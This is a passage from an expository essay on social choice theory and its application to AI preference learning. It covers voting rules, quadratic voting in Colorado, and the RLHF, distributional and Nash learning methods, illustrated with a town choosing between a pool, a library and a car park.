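One way out is to drop the requirement that the rule work for every possible profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears who must agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible, Mama as cold as possible, and Baby likes it warm but would rather have it hot than cold. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each bear has a favourite point on the scale from cold to hot and likes porridge less the further it is from that point in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on the same scale, head-to-head majorities never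 form a cycle and the median voter's favourite wins, which here is Baby's warm porridge.

Preferences about cost or size are often single-peaked. Discussion may also make preferences more single-peaked, and the encyclopedia cites a 2013 study by the political theorist Christian List and colleagues that found this effect in some cases. The town's profile is single-peaked if the plans are ordered pool, library, car park, which is why head-to-head voting gave a clear ranking. But this doesn't help the forty in case X, who get nothing if the Condorcet winner is chosen.

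Another way out is to give up independence. Conitzer and colleagues regard this as the general lesson for anyone who wants to combine rankings without giving someone a dictator's power or a veto. Independence is also less natural than its name suggests. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would require the group's ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. If many voters placed Nader between Bush and Gore, that might indicate they saw a wide gap between the two. Stanford's chapter gives a weaker condition, which the Borda count satisfies, that lets the choice between two options depend on how many others each voter places between them.

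However, the number of options a voter ranks between two others is only a guess at how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. Each of the forty voters ranks the car park between the library and the pool. In case X, the gap between those two is ten points, and the Borda count correctly chooses the library. In case Y, the gap is only two points, but the Borda count still chooses the library, and welfare is 460 points lower as a result.

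Voters can also give more information than a ranking. If they grade each option on a shared scale, say from "terrible" to "excellent", the town can choose the option with the highest median grade. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that grading, which his theorem left out, changes the nature of voting. But voters have to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards can differ widely, an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies.

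Median grades can also hide large differences in scores. If residents use their scores as grades, the pool wins in both cases, with a median of 10 against the library's 9 in case X and 1 in case Y. In case X, the result would be the same if the forty had given the pool 9 instead of 0.

### Insincere ballots

The 21 residents who overturned the Borda result could still prefer the library to the car park and rank it last only to help the pool. Each insincere ballot takes one point from the library, which leads by 20, so 21 are enough. The forty can't retaliate, because they already put the pool last. When critics raised this weakness, Borda is said to have replied indignantly that his scheme was for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who recommended the same method centuries earlier, wanted voters to swear oaths and rid themselves of sin before voting.

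Other rules have the same weakness. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a theorem about rules that choose one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, then either one voter always decides the winner or a voter acting alone can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. One voter can also change the result in the town. If twenty of the sixty rank the library last, the Borda count is tied at 120 points each. If ties go to the library, a twenty-first person can change the winner by doing the same.

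The theorem shows that opportunities for manipulation exist, but not how common they are. To exploit one, a voter must know a lot about how others will vote, which is easier in a committee of nine than in a national election. Voters can also remove the opportunity by choosing among options with a natural order. Suppose each resident names an ideal length for the pool and the median wins. A resident who wants a longer pool than the median gains nothing by asking for an even longer one, and asking for one shorter than the median can only make the pool shorter. She therefore does best by naming the length she actually wants, whatever the others do.

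### How much welfare rankings can lose

Even if every resident votes honestly, the rankings are the same in cases X and Y. Any deterministic rule (one that always picks the same winner from the same ballots) must therefore make the same choice in both cases and lose points in at least one. If it chooses the pool, the town gets 600 points in case X when it could have had 940. If it chooses the library, the town gets 460 points in case Y when it could have had 920.

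Researchers measure this kind of loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible total welfare to the welfare a rule achieves from limited information. A distortion of 1 means the rule always achieves the best total. On these two cases alone, the worst ratio is 940/600, or about 1.57, for a rule that chooses the pool, and 920/460, or 2, for one that chooses the library.

The full definition covers every profile and every set of scores consistent with it. If scores can take any value from zero up, the ratio has no limit even for the town's single profile, because the sixty might get almost nothing from any plan while the forty badly want the library. The ratio is limited if each resident's scores must add up to 1. If the town chooses the pool, the worst case is that the sixty are almost indifferent, with about a third of a point for each plan, and the forty care only about the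 library. The pool then yields 20 points and the library 60, a ratio of 3. If the town chooses the library, the worst case is that the sixty care only about the pool and the forty are almost indifferent. The library then yields about 13 points and the pool about 73, a ratio of 5.5. The pool is therefore the safer choice for a town that knows only the rankings and wants to limit the worst-case ratio.

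A rule that uses chance can do better on average. If the town held a lottery with a 58% chance of the pool and a 42% chance of the library, it could expect 79% of the best possible welfare in either case. But few councils would want to justify such a lottery to residents.

### Votes at a rising price

The most direct way to record intensity is to have residents score each plan and add up the scores. With honest scores, the library wins in case X by 940 to 600. But this method has no penalty for exaggerating, so the sixty who slightly prefer the pool can make it win by scoring the library 0 instead of 9, which cuts the library's total to 400.

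Quadratic voting makes voters pay more to exaggerate their preferences. In a choice between two options, voters buy as many votes as they like and pay the square of that number. One vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The option with more votes wins.

The first vote costs 1 unit, the second a further 3 and the third a further 5, so each vote costs 2 units more than the last. A vote is worth the voter's stake multiplied by the chance that the vote changes the result, and she should keep buying until the next vote costs more than that. If everyone faces the same chance, someone with ten times the stake buys ten times as many votes. No other type of pricing makes votes proportional to stakes. At a flat price, a voter who found one vote worth buying would want the next one too, so the voters with the largest stakes would buy nearly all of them. If the total price were the cube of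 the number of votes, votes would rise only with the square root of the stake.

Suppose each resident buys one vote for every point of difference between their welfare with the pool and with the library. The library then wins by 400 to 60 in case X and the pool wins by 540 to 80 in case Y, so the town chooses the plan with the higher total welfare in both cases.

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, prove that the expected loss of welfare shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. They assume two options and voters who pay in money, which is worth the same to everyone. Each voter knows only their own stake, and stakes are independent draws from a distribution that everyone knows. Voters can buy fractions of a vote, and a very close result counts as something between a win and a loss.

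The proof is harder than the argument about prices suggests, because voters don't all have the same chance of changing the result. If the group as a whole leans towards the pool, someone with nearly the strongest possible preference for the library may find it worth buying enough votes to overturn the result alone. Lalley and Weyl show that the chance that the electorate includes such a person is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, so in a large electorate these extremists do little damage on average. The theorem applies to very large electorates, so it gives no firm guarantee for a town of 100. It also gives no firm guarantee when one campaign shifts many people's preferences together, because their stakes are then not independent.

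The most obvious objection is that richer voters could buy more votes. If the forty in case X were much poorer than the sixty, votes bought with money would favour the pool, as would a welfare measure based on willingness to pay. According to an abstract on Election Law Blog, the original proposal would have let the wealthy buy votes, while Posner and Weyl's book *Radical Markets* proposes giving every voter an equal number of credits instead.

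Giving everyone equal credits removes the advantage of wealth, but when there is only one question to vote on, it also removes the reason to hold back. If each resident has 100 credits that are useless afterwards, everyone buys ten votes and the pool wins by 600 to 400 in both cases, just as under majority rule. Credits show how strongly people feel only if they must be spread over many decisions. Even then, they show only how much a person cares about one decision compared with the others on the list. Someone who cares deeply about ten proposals can spend less on each than someone who cares mildly about just one.

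Collusion is another problem. One person pays 100 units for ten votes, while ten people who buy one vote each pay 10 units in total. A voter can therefore get the same influence for a tenth of the price by recruiting nine friends or creating nine fake identities.

### Quadratic voting in Colorado

Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives tried quadratic voting in 2019. The state legislature had more than 100 spending bills that would together cost over $120 million, and about $40 million to pay for them. The Colorado Sun (2019) reports that the year before, each House Democrat had cast 15 votes for 15 bills, which produced what the organiser, Chris Hansen, called a "big blob" of bills with similar totals. In 2019 members received tokens to spread over the bills and voted anonymously by computer. The number of tokens needed was the square of the number of votes a member cast for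 a bill. A bill on the gender pay gap came first, and health measures took five of the top ten places.

Hansen said that the vote gave a better signal with less noise. *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* also reports a clear set of priorities. It is an account by RadicalxChange, the foundation that promotes the method and helped to run the poll. Neither source is neutral, and nobody measured whether the legislature made better choices as a result. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills that year instead, and the senator in charge found this more straightforward. Party leaders also kept a large role in the final decisions and funded some bills that had ranked low in both chambers.

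The token totals are a poor guide to which bills mattered most to members. Proposals to legalise sports betting and to end taxpayer refunds permanently were among the most important of the session, but received fewer votes. Hansen thought members had correctly seen that these would go ahead anyway and saved their tokens for bills in doubt. That fits the theory, which predicts that voters will consider where a vote would make a difference.

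The experiment ended because the votes were secret. A conservative non-profit sued the Democratic leaders, complaining that the system concealed and deleted individual members' votes (Denver District Court, 2024). In January 2024 the judge ruled that the anonymous ballots broke the state's open meetings law because the public could not hold representatives to account for their votes (The Colorado Sun, 2024). He still called quadratic voting "a useful tool" (Roberts, *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system violates Colorado’s open meetings law*) and allowed legislators to keep using it if they published their votes. But Democrats had adopted a different process by April (Goodland, *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*).

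Hansen valued anonymity because it let members vote for what they wanted without political pressure. Citizens who vote for themselves can have that protection, but representatives spend tokens on behalf of their voters, who have good reason to want to see how the tokens are used.

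## The case for learning a single model of preferences

House Democrats in Colorado had only a little over 100 bills to compare. A chatbot with millions of users has to choose an answer every time someone types a question, and each question has a practically unlimited number of possible answers. Even 1,000 answers to one question would form 499,500 pairs. Nobody could hold a vote on every pair, and a market on a question as minor as whether an email should open with a joke would attract few traders.

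A learned preference model can handle choices on this scale because it works from a sample. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) contrast reward learning with an election, which uses a ballot from every voter to pick a winner from a fixed list of candidates. Reward learning uses some people's comparisons of some options to produce a function that can score any option, including, in their analogy, a new candidate. If the town's residents had compared a few hundred buildings instead of three, a model might learn that they value places for children and dislike traffic. It could then score a skate park that nobody had proposed. The score might be wrong, but the council would have it within a second and could then score other versions, such as a skate park with a café.

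People who supply comparisons don't have to define what they want. A labeller only has to pick the better of two answers, whereas a decision market cannot open until someone has written down a measure of welfare. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can describe it formally. Lambert similarly argues that people can tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one. This weakens Tyler Cowen's objection that values and beliefs are hard to separate, because nobody has to separate them. However, a labeller's false beliefs then enter the data along with her values.

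### Where developers use these models

Developers rely on preferences mainly for questions without a right answer. According to Lambert, they can reward a chatbot automatically for a correct sum or a program that passes its tests, but they need preferences to decide which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. Some comparisons come from paid labellers who follow pages of instructions, and others from users, as when ChatGPT shows two answers side by side. A typical labelling contract costs about $500,000, and buyers throw out much of the first batches while they work out what they want. Companies also pay to have chatbots tested on people's preferences. Arena, whose public leaderboard ranks chatbots by users' comparisons, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within eight months of starting to sell such tests.

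Some comparisons apply a rule or principle instead of recording someone's taste. If a user asks for a reply in lowercase, a program can check which of two answers obeys and label the pair without a human annotator. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method uses a written set of principles to guide comparisons. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle as a voter, so combining helpfulness with harmlessness becomes a voting problem.

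The mathematics of the procedure is public, but few developers publish their preference data along with how they collected it, so outsiders can't tell whether a finished chatbot reflects the instructions that labellers received. Lambert thinks that practice has shifted from matching human preferences towards making models effective.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

RLHF begins with a prompt, such as "What should the town build on the vacant site?", and two possible answers. A labeller picks the better answer, and developers repeat this with many prompts, answers and people.

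Developers then assume that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that makes the chance of preferring one option to another depend on the difference between their scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises an option's chance to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. Only differences matter, so adding the same number to every score has no effect.

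The likelihood of a set of scores is the probability that the formula gives to all the choices labellers actually made, which is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Developers want the scores with the highest likelihood. In practice they minimise its negative logarithm, which has one term for each comparison:

loss = sum of ln(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser)))

A comparison adds only 0.13 to the loss if the winner's score is two points higher, but 2.13 if it is two points lower.

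A common type of reward model is a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. The model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so each comparison also affects the scores of answers that nobody compared.

The last step trains the chatbot itself. Its policy, π, gives each possible answer a probability. Developers want a policy with a high average reward, but they also want it to stay close to the starting model, π₀, so they maximise

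average reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term penalizes the new policy π for drifting from π₀. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the new policy gives. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they drift apart. A larger penalty weight λ penalizes the same drift more heavily.

If training could choose any policy at all, the best one would be

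π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes λ × ln Z − λ × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when π is π*, so no other policy can do better. A real training run only approximates this solution.

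### When comparisons reveal intensity

Suppose one resident answers the same question many times, making random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If she picks the library over the pool 73% of the time, the library is one point ahead for her, and if she picks it 95% of the time, it is three points ahead. A single answer shows only which option she picked, but many answers together show how strongly she prefers it. The model measures that strength relative to her own inconsistency, so a resident who sometimes clicks at random will seem to care less than he does.

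When developers combine many people's answers, differences between people look the same as one person's inconsistency. If every resident always chooses the plan they prefer, 60% of comparisons favour the pool over the library in both case X and case Y. A model fitted to that pair alone puts the pool ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. This gap depends only on how many people are on each side, so it would be the same whether each of the forty who prefer the library had one point at stake or ten.

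Pooled answers carry some information about intensity if people make fewer mistakes when they have more at stake. Suppose residents make Bradley–Terry errors based on their scores. In case X, each of the sixty would choose the pool over the library 73% of the time and each of the forty would almost never choose it, so the pool would win 44% of the comparisons. In case Y, each of the sixty would almost always choose the pool and each of the forty, with two points at stake, would choose it 12% of the time, so the pool would win 65% of the comparisons. The comparisons would then favour the better plan in both cases.

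But as the stake grows, mistakes soon become so rare that someone with ten points at stake is hardly more consistent than someone with five. If the sixty in case X gave the library 7 instead of 9, they would choose the pool 95% of the time. The pool would then win 57% of all comparisons, although the sixty have only 180 points at stake and the forty have 400.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank options by their average utility, even with unlimited data. This is because different populations can produce the same comparisons even when their average utilities differ.

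Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that bounds the distortion when labellers' scores lie between 0 and 1 and their errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bounds depend on η, which measures how sharply labellers' choices respond to a difference in score. If developers drop the drift penalty and always give the answer with the highest fitted reward, distortion grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². No method that gets one comparison from each labeller can guarantee a distortion much below η/2. The guarantee is therefore weakest when labellers choose most consistently, because consistent choices reveal little about how strongly they feel.

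### Why pooled training acts as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks options in the same order as the Borda count. This holds only if developers sample all pairs equally often, have enough data to know the true share of people who prefer each option in a pair, and let each option take any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published on paired comparisons in 1929.

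Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer option y to option z, and let σ(t) stand for 1/(1 + e^−t), the Bradley–Terry probability for a gap of t points. At the lowest possible loss, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of P(y, z)

where z runs over all the other options. The right-hand side is the option's Borda count divided by the number of voters, because each voter gives y one point for every option ranked below it. The left-hand side is the total that the fitted model predicts. So the model can get individual pairs wrong, but it must get each option's total right.

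We add one half to both sides, as if each option also had a tied contest with itself. The left-hand side is then the same increasing function of the score for every option, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

If everyone agrees, the loss keeps falling as the scores spread further apart, so no finite set of scores is best. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change their order.

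In the town, the pool's Borda count of 120 gives a total of 1.2, the library's 140 gives 1.4 and the car park's 40 gives 0.4. If we fix the pool's score at 0, the scores that meet all three conditions are about 0.31 for the library and −1.24 for the car park.

| Comparison | Residents who prefer the first plan | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Library over pool | 40% | 58% |
| Pool over car park | 60% | 78% |
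| Library over car park | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that most residents prefer the library to the pool, but most prefer the pool. No single set of scores can match all three comparisons. The model scores the library higher than the pool because everyone prefers the library to the car park, while only 60% prefer the pool to the car park.

Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to recommend each plan. The formula for the best policy then gives these probabilities:

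| Plan | Fitted score | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 0.31 | 51% | 95% |
| Pool | 0 | 38% | 5% |
| Car park | −1.24 | 11% | Almost 0% |

With the higher penalty, the chatbot still recommends the car park about one time in nine, even though every resident prefers the library. With the lower penalty, a lead of less than a third of a point is enough to make a recommendation nearly certain. A low penalty also makes errors in the reward model easier to exploit.

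The result also depends on the starting model. If that model recommended the pool 90% of the time and each of the other two options 5%, the library's share would rise to only 7% with a penalty weight of 1, and to 54% with a weight of 0.1.

The choice of pairs can also change the winner. If developers never asked anyone to compare the library with the car park, the model could match the other two comparisons exactly by putting the pool 0.41 points above both. Halpern and colleagues point out that many prominent systems replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before training, instead of using the raw shares. This produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. The pool would come first under this rule because it wins both of its contests.

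Near-copies also cause trouble, and a chatbot produces many versions of the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose the council adds three more pools that differ only in the colour of their tiles, and residents split evenly over the colours. On average, each pool then gets a Borda count of 270 and the library gets 260, so the pools overtake the library even though nobody has changed their mind about swimming or books. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Developers then have to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close neighbours.

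### What happens to the voting axioms

When every option has its own freely fitted score, Bradley–Terry training, like the Borda count, respects unanimous preferences but can reject an option that a majority ranks first. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) give an example in which three people rank blue first, red second and green last, while two rank red first, green second and blue last. Red wins the Borda count with 7 points to blue's 6. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a chatbot should answer "blue", as most of the group would.

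Real reward models can't give every answer a free score, because they have to extend to answers that nobody judged. This can cost them unanimity too. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied a simple kind of model that describes each answer by a few numbers, or features, and scores it by a weighted sum. They tested the training against two axioms:

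- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer must get the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the model can represent a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, training must produce that ranking.

Bradley–Terry training can violate both, even when every labeller gives a complete ranking. Ge and colleagues prove the same for a wide class of loss functions, including every strictly convex loss that is not minimised at zero.

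Hollender and Kraiczy point out that four answers are enough to violate unanimity. In the example below, two thirds of the labellers like both features and give the second twice the weight of the first. The other third want as little as possible of the first feature and ignore the second.

| Answer | Features | Score for two thirds | Score for one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
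| B | 1, 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Every labeller prefers D to C, but the best-fitting weights are about 0.33 and 0.21, so D gets the lower reward. The two groups disagree about every other pair, and those pairs largely determine the weights because their features differ more. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget, since disagreement keeps the weights small and the pairs that are most common or furthest apart have the most influence over how training allocates them.

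The error in this example is tiny, and a chatbot would give C and D almost equally often. Large groups of people also rarely agree completely. The failure matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, because an answer could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward.

A more flexible model would handle these four answers, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomial formulas of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably limited parameters. For polynomials, they construct a larger set of answers for each higher degree. These results rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show how often a reward model with billions of parameters makes this mistake on real data. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that well-balanced comparisons can restore unanimity for weighted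 sums in an idealised setting, where the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and all have the same length, though majority consistency can still fail in that setting.

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule that meets both axioms. It ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, as far as a weighted sum can represent that ranking, and never overrides a unanimous preference. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing methods.

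Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note a wrong value in the original proof, which they say can be corrected. They also tested a training method that penalises a weighted sum for each unanimous or majority preference it reverses. On a real dataset with separate labels from each person, this method produced 16% fewer violations than ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

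### Is the Borda winner a bad choice?

A company that must give everyone the same answer may have good reason to want the Borda winner. In the colour example, red is everyone's first or second choice, while blue is the last choice of two of the five people. Every resident ranks the library first or second, and forty rank the pool last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over intense support from a narrower majority. The usual complaint is that the method rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

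Broad acceptability is a sensible aim when one system serves people who can't easily choose another. That aim works well for the town in case X, but a model trained on the rankings would recommend the library in case Y too, as the Borda count does.

Another defence of a single model is that most disagreement may be noise. Labellers get tired, misread answers and change their minds. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model trained on pooled labels ranks options by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for each option, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. These assumptions are plausible when labellers are all trying to judge the same thing, such as which explanation is clearer. Pooling then corrects individual mistakes, much as a majority vote does in Condorcet's jury theorem.

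The town in case X doesn't meet this condition, because residents' scores for the pool range from 0 to 10 while their scores for the library are all 9 or 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example that also fails to meet it, a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes it mention the grant less. This helps the majority a little but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

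Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran experiments on comparisons that Anthropic had collected under two sets of instructions. Some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data matched the labeller's choice in 72.6% of new helpfulness comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. A perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match at least as many, so no more than about 27% of those labels can have gone against the majority. The true share may be much lower, because some of the mismatches are the model's errors.

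To measure how much of the variation in scores came from something other than the answers, they trained models that estimate a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation when the training data covered only helpfulness, 77% when it covered only harmlessness and 53% when it mixed the two. A second version gave 63%, 53% and 41%, so the exact amounts depend heavily on the type of model. In both versions, the answers explained the least variation when the data contained two different instructions.

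Some of the disagreement in the mixed data therefore came from labellers answering different questions rather than from noise. This also affected which answers the reward models preferred when comparing safe answers with harmful ones that users had obtained through jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards). An ordinary reward model trained on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, and one trained on the helpfulness data did so 52% of the time. The model trained on both preferred it 25% of the time.

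## The case for keeping disagreement in what is learned

A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons gives each answer a single score, which cannot show that labellers disagreed or that they were answering two different questions. Critics of RLHF see this as a design flaw that more data would not fix. If people want different things, a developer who fits one score to all of them decides whose wishes prevail, perhaps without noticing.

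Conitzer and colleagues want developers to make that decision openly, using social choice theory. Developers would have to say who gives feedback, in what form, and which rule combines it. They could draw a representative sample of the people an AI system affects, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let those people elect representatives. The rule could set a probability for each answer instead of picking a single best one, since a chatbot already chooses its words partly at random. It could also select a few answers that together cover what people want, for the chatbot to list in one reply.

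### Estimating how far people disagree

The smallest change is to the reward model itself. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, the model estimates a spread of scores for each answer. In one version the spread is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and the chance that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A beats B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

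where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Developers choose the means and spreads that make the labellers' actual choices most likely. A second version drops the bell curve and estimates a probability for each of several fixed scores.

A wide spread in an answer's estimated scores flags it as one that people dispute, so developers can inspect it before release. They can also rank answers cautiously, using the bottom 1% of each answer's estimated scores instead of the average. On Anthropic's mixed data, an ordinary reward model ranked the harmful answer to a jailbreak higher 25% of the time. Cautious ranking cut this to 20% for models that used bell curves and 13% for models that used fixed scores, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. When the same models ranked answers by their average scores, they put the harmful answer higher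 more than 30% of the time, so the improvement came from the cautious ranking. The test measured how the reward models ranked answers, not what a chatbot trained with them would write.

In the town, a single set of scores could not match all three comparisons between plans, but bell curves can match them almost exactly. Suppose the library has a mean of 0.01, the car park 0 and the pool 0.26, with a spread of 1 for the pool and almost none for the others. The formula then gives the pool a 60% chance of beating each rival and the library a nearly 100% chance of beating the car park. The pool's wide spread marks it as disputed, so a cautious ranking puts the library first.

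Flagging the pool as divisive is right in case X, where residents score it 10 or 0. In case Y they score the pool 10 or 8 and the library 1 or 10, so the library is the plan that divides them, but the model still flags the pool because the comparisons are identical. A spread fitted to comparisons alone can show that people disagree, but it doesn't reliably show which option they disagree about most. The method has no guarantee against this mistake.

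### Answers that no rival can beat

Nash learning from human feedback replaces scores with estimates of the share of people who prefer one answer to another. Developers then treat the choice of a policy as a game between two players. Each player picks a policy, each policy produces an answer, and the player whose answer more people prefer wins by the size of that majority. Developers look for a policy that no other policy beats on average, called a Nash equilibrium.

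This table gives the winning margins for the town, in votes:

| | Against the pool | Against the library | Against the car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pool** | 0 | +20 | +20 |
| **Library** | −20 | 0 | +100 |
| **Car park** | −20 | −100 | 0 |

The pool never loses, so the equilibrium is always to choose it. RLHF favours the library because it beats the car park unanimously, but that win doesn't help in the game, since no sensible opponent would play the car park.

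If majorities form a cycle, the equilibrium is a lottery. In the example from Conitzer and colleagues in which three voting rules choose three different winners, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven. The equilibrium lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. Against C, it wins by three votes when it picks B and loses by seven when it picks A, so its average margin is zero. Its average margin against A and B is also zero.

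Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning approximates it, and they cite a 2020 result that it is the only rule using chance that satisfies suitably adapted versions of Arrow's conditions. Adding near-copies of an option also doesn't increase the total probability that one of them is chosen. If the council added three pools that differed only in their tiles, the four pools would share the probability that one pool had before.

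Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with 2,048 simulated comparisons based on their colour example. RLHF trained the model to answer "red", the Borda winner, almost every time, while a form of Nash learning trained it to answer "blue", the majority's favourite. When the researchers removed green, which nobody had ranked first, the RLHF model switched to blue and the Nash model still answered blue. With cyclic preferences, the Nash model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled arbitrarily on green. The experiment confirms the theory on a question with three one-word answers, but it does not show that users would prefer a chatbot trained with Nash learning.

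### How much welfare each method can lose

A policy that wins majority contests could still serve people badly if the minority cares much more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how badly. They assume scores from 0 to 1 and Bradley–Terry errors, with η again standing for how sharply people's choices respond to a difference in score. Given unlimited comparisons, the distortion of Nash learning is at most

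(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

No method can achieve a lower bound than that when each person gives one comparison and there are many possible answers. For RLHF with no limit on drift from the starting model, the best known guarantee is the square of this number.

| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Nash learning: distortion at most | RLHF without a drift limit: distortion at most |
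|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The true worst case for RLHF may be better than the figure in the last column. Gölz and colleagues show only that, when η is large, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice the figure for Nash learning.

The proof for Nash learning is short. An equilibrium policy at least ties with every rival, including the policy with the highest possible average utility. Write U(x) for the average utility of policy x. Let p be the chance that someone chooses an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0, and let ℓ be (p − ½)/η. The Bradley–Terry curve is steepest where two scores are equal and flattens as they move apart, which gives

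P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ η × (U(x)/4 − ℓ × U(y))

for any two policies. If x is the equilibrium and y the best policy, the left-hand side is at least zero. U(x) is then at least 4ℓ times U(y), and 1/(4ℓ) is the formula above.

The gap between the methods becomes much wider when developers limit how far the chatbot can drift, because RLHF's worst case then grows exponentially with η while the bound for Nash learning stays the same.

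For example, suppose η is 10 and there are three answers. Two people in every 10,000 value B at 1 and A and C at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Labellers compare A and B almost entirely with C, and both nearly always lose. But B wins about 2.5 comparisons in 10,000, mostly because of the few people who value it, and A wins only about 2.2, so the reward model scores B above A. If the starting model almost never gives answer C and the drift limit keeps it that way, RLHF pushes the chatbot towards B. Average utility is then 0.0002, while A would give about 0.1, or 500 times as much. Nash learning compares A with B directly, and 73% of people would choose A, so it favours A over B.

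This example depends on labellers comparing a mix of answers very different from the mix the chatbot produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match, so the exponential result is mainly a warning about how developers select pairs and may not hold for every chatbot. The same concern applies to Arena's leaderboard, which fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes and compares new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others.

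We can also learn little about the town from the bounds. If residents never make mistakes, η is effectively infinite and the bounds guarantee nothing. Nash learning then chooses the pool in both cases, which loses 340 points of welfare in case X. If residents make Bradley–Terry errors based on their ten-point scores, both Nash learning and RLHF choose the better plan in each case.

### Giving each group a share

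With error-free comparisons, Nash learning gives nothing to the forty residents who want a library, and it would still give them nothing if there were forty-nine. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that both RLHF and Nash learning can switch from one answer to its opposite when a few people change sides. They propose population-proportional alignment, which aims to produce each answer roughly in proportion to the share of people who rank it first.

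Comparisons limit how many people can rank an answer first, though they don't reveal the actual number. If 40% of people prefer the library to the pool, at most 40% can have the library as their favourite. The method finds each answer's worst result against any rival and chooses the answer with probability proportional to that result. The pool's worst result is 60%, the library's is 40% and the car park's is 0, so the method chooses the pool 60% of the time and the library 40%. Expected welfare is 736 points in both cases, or about four fifths of the best possible total.

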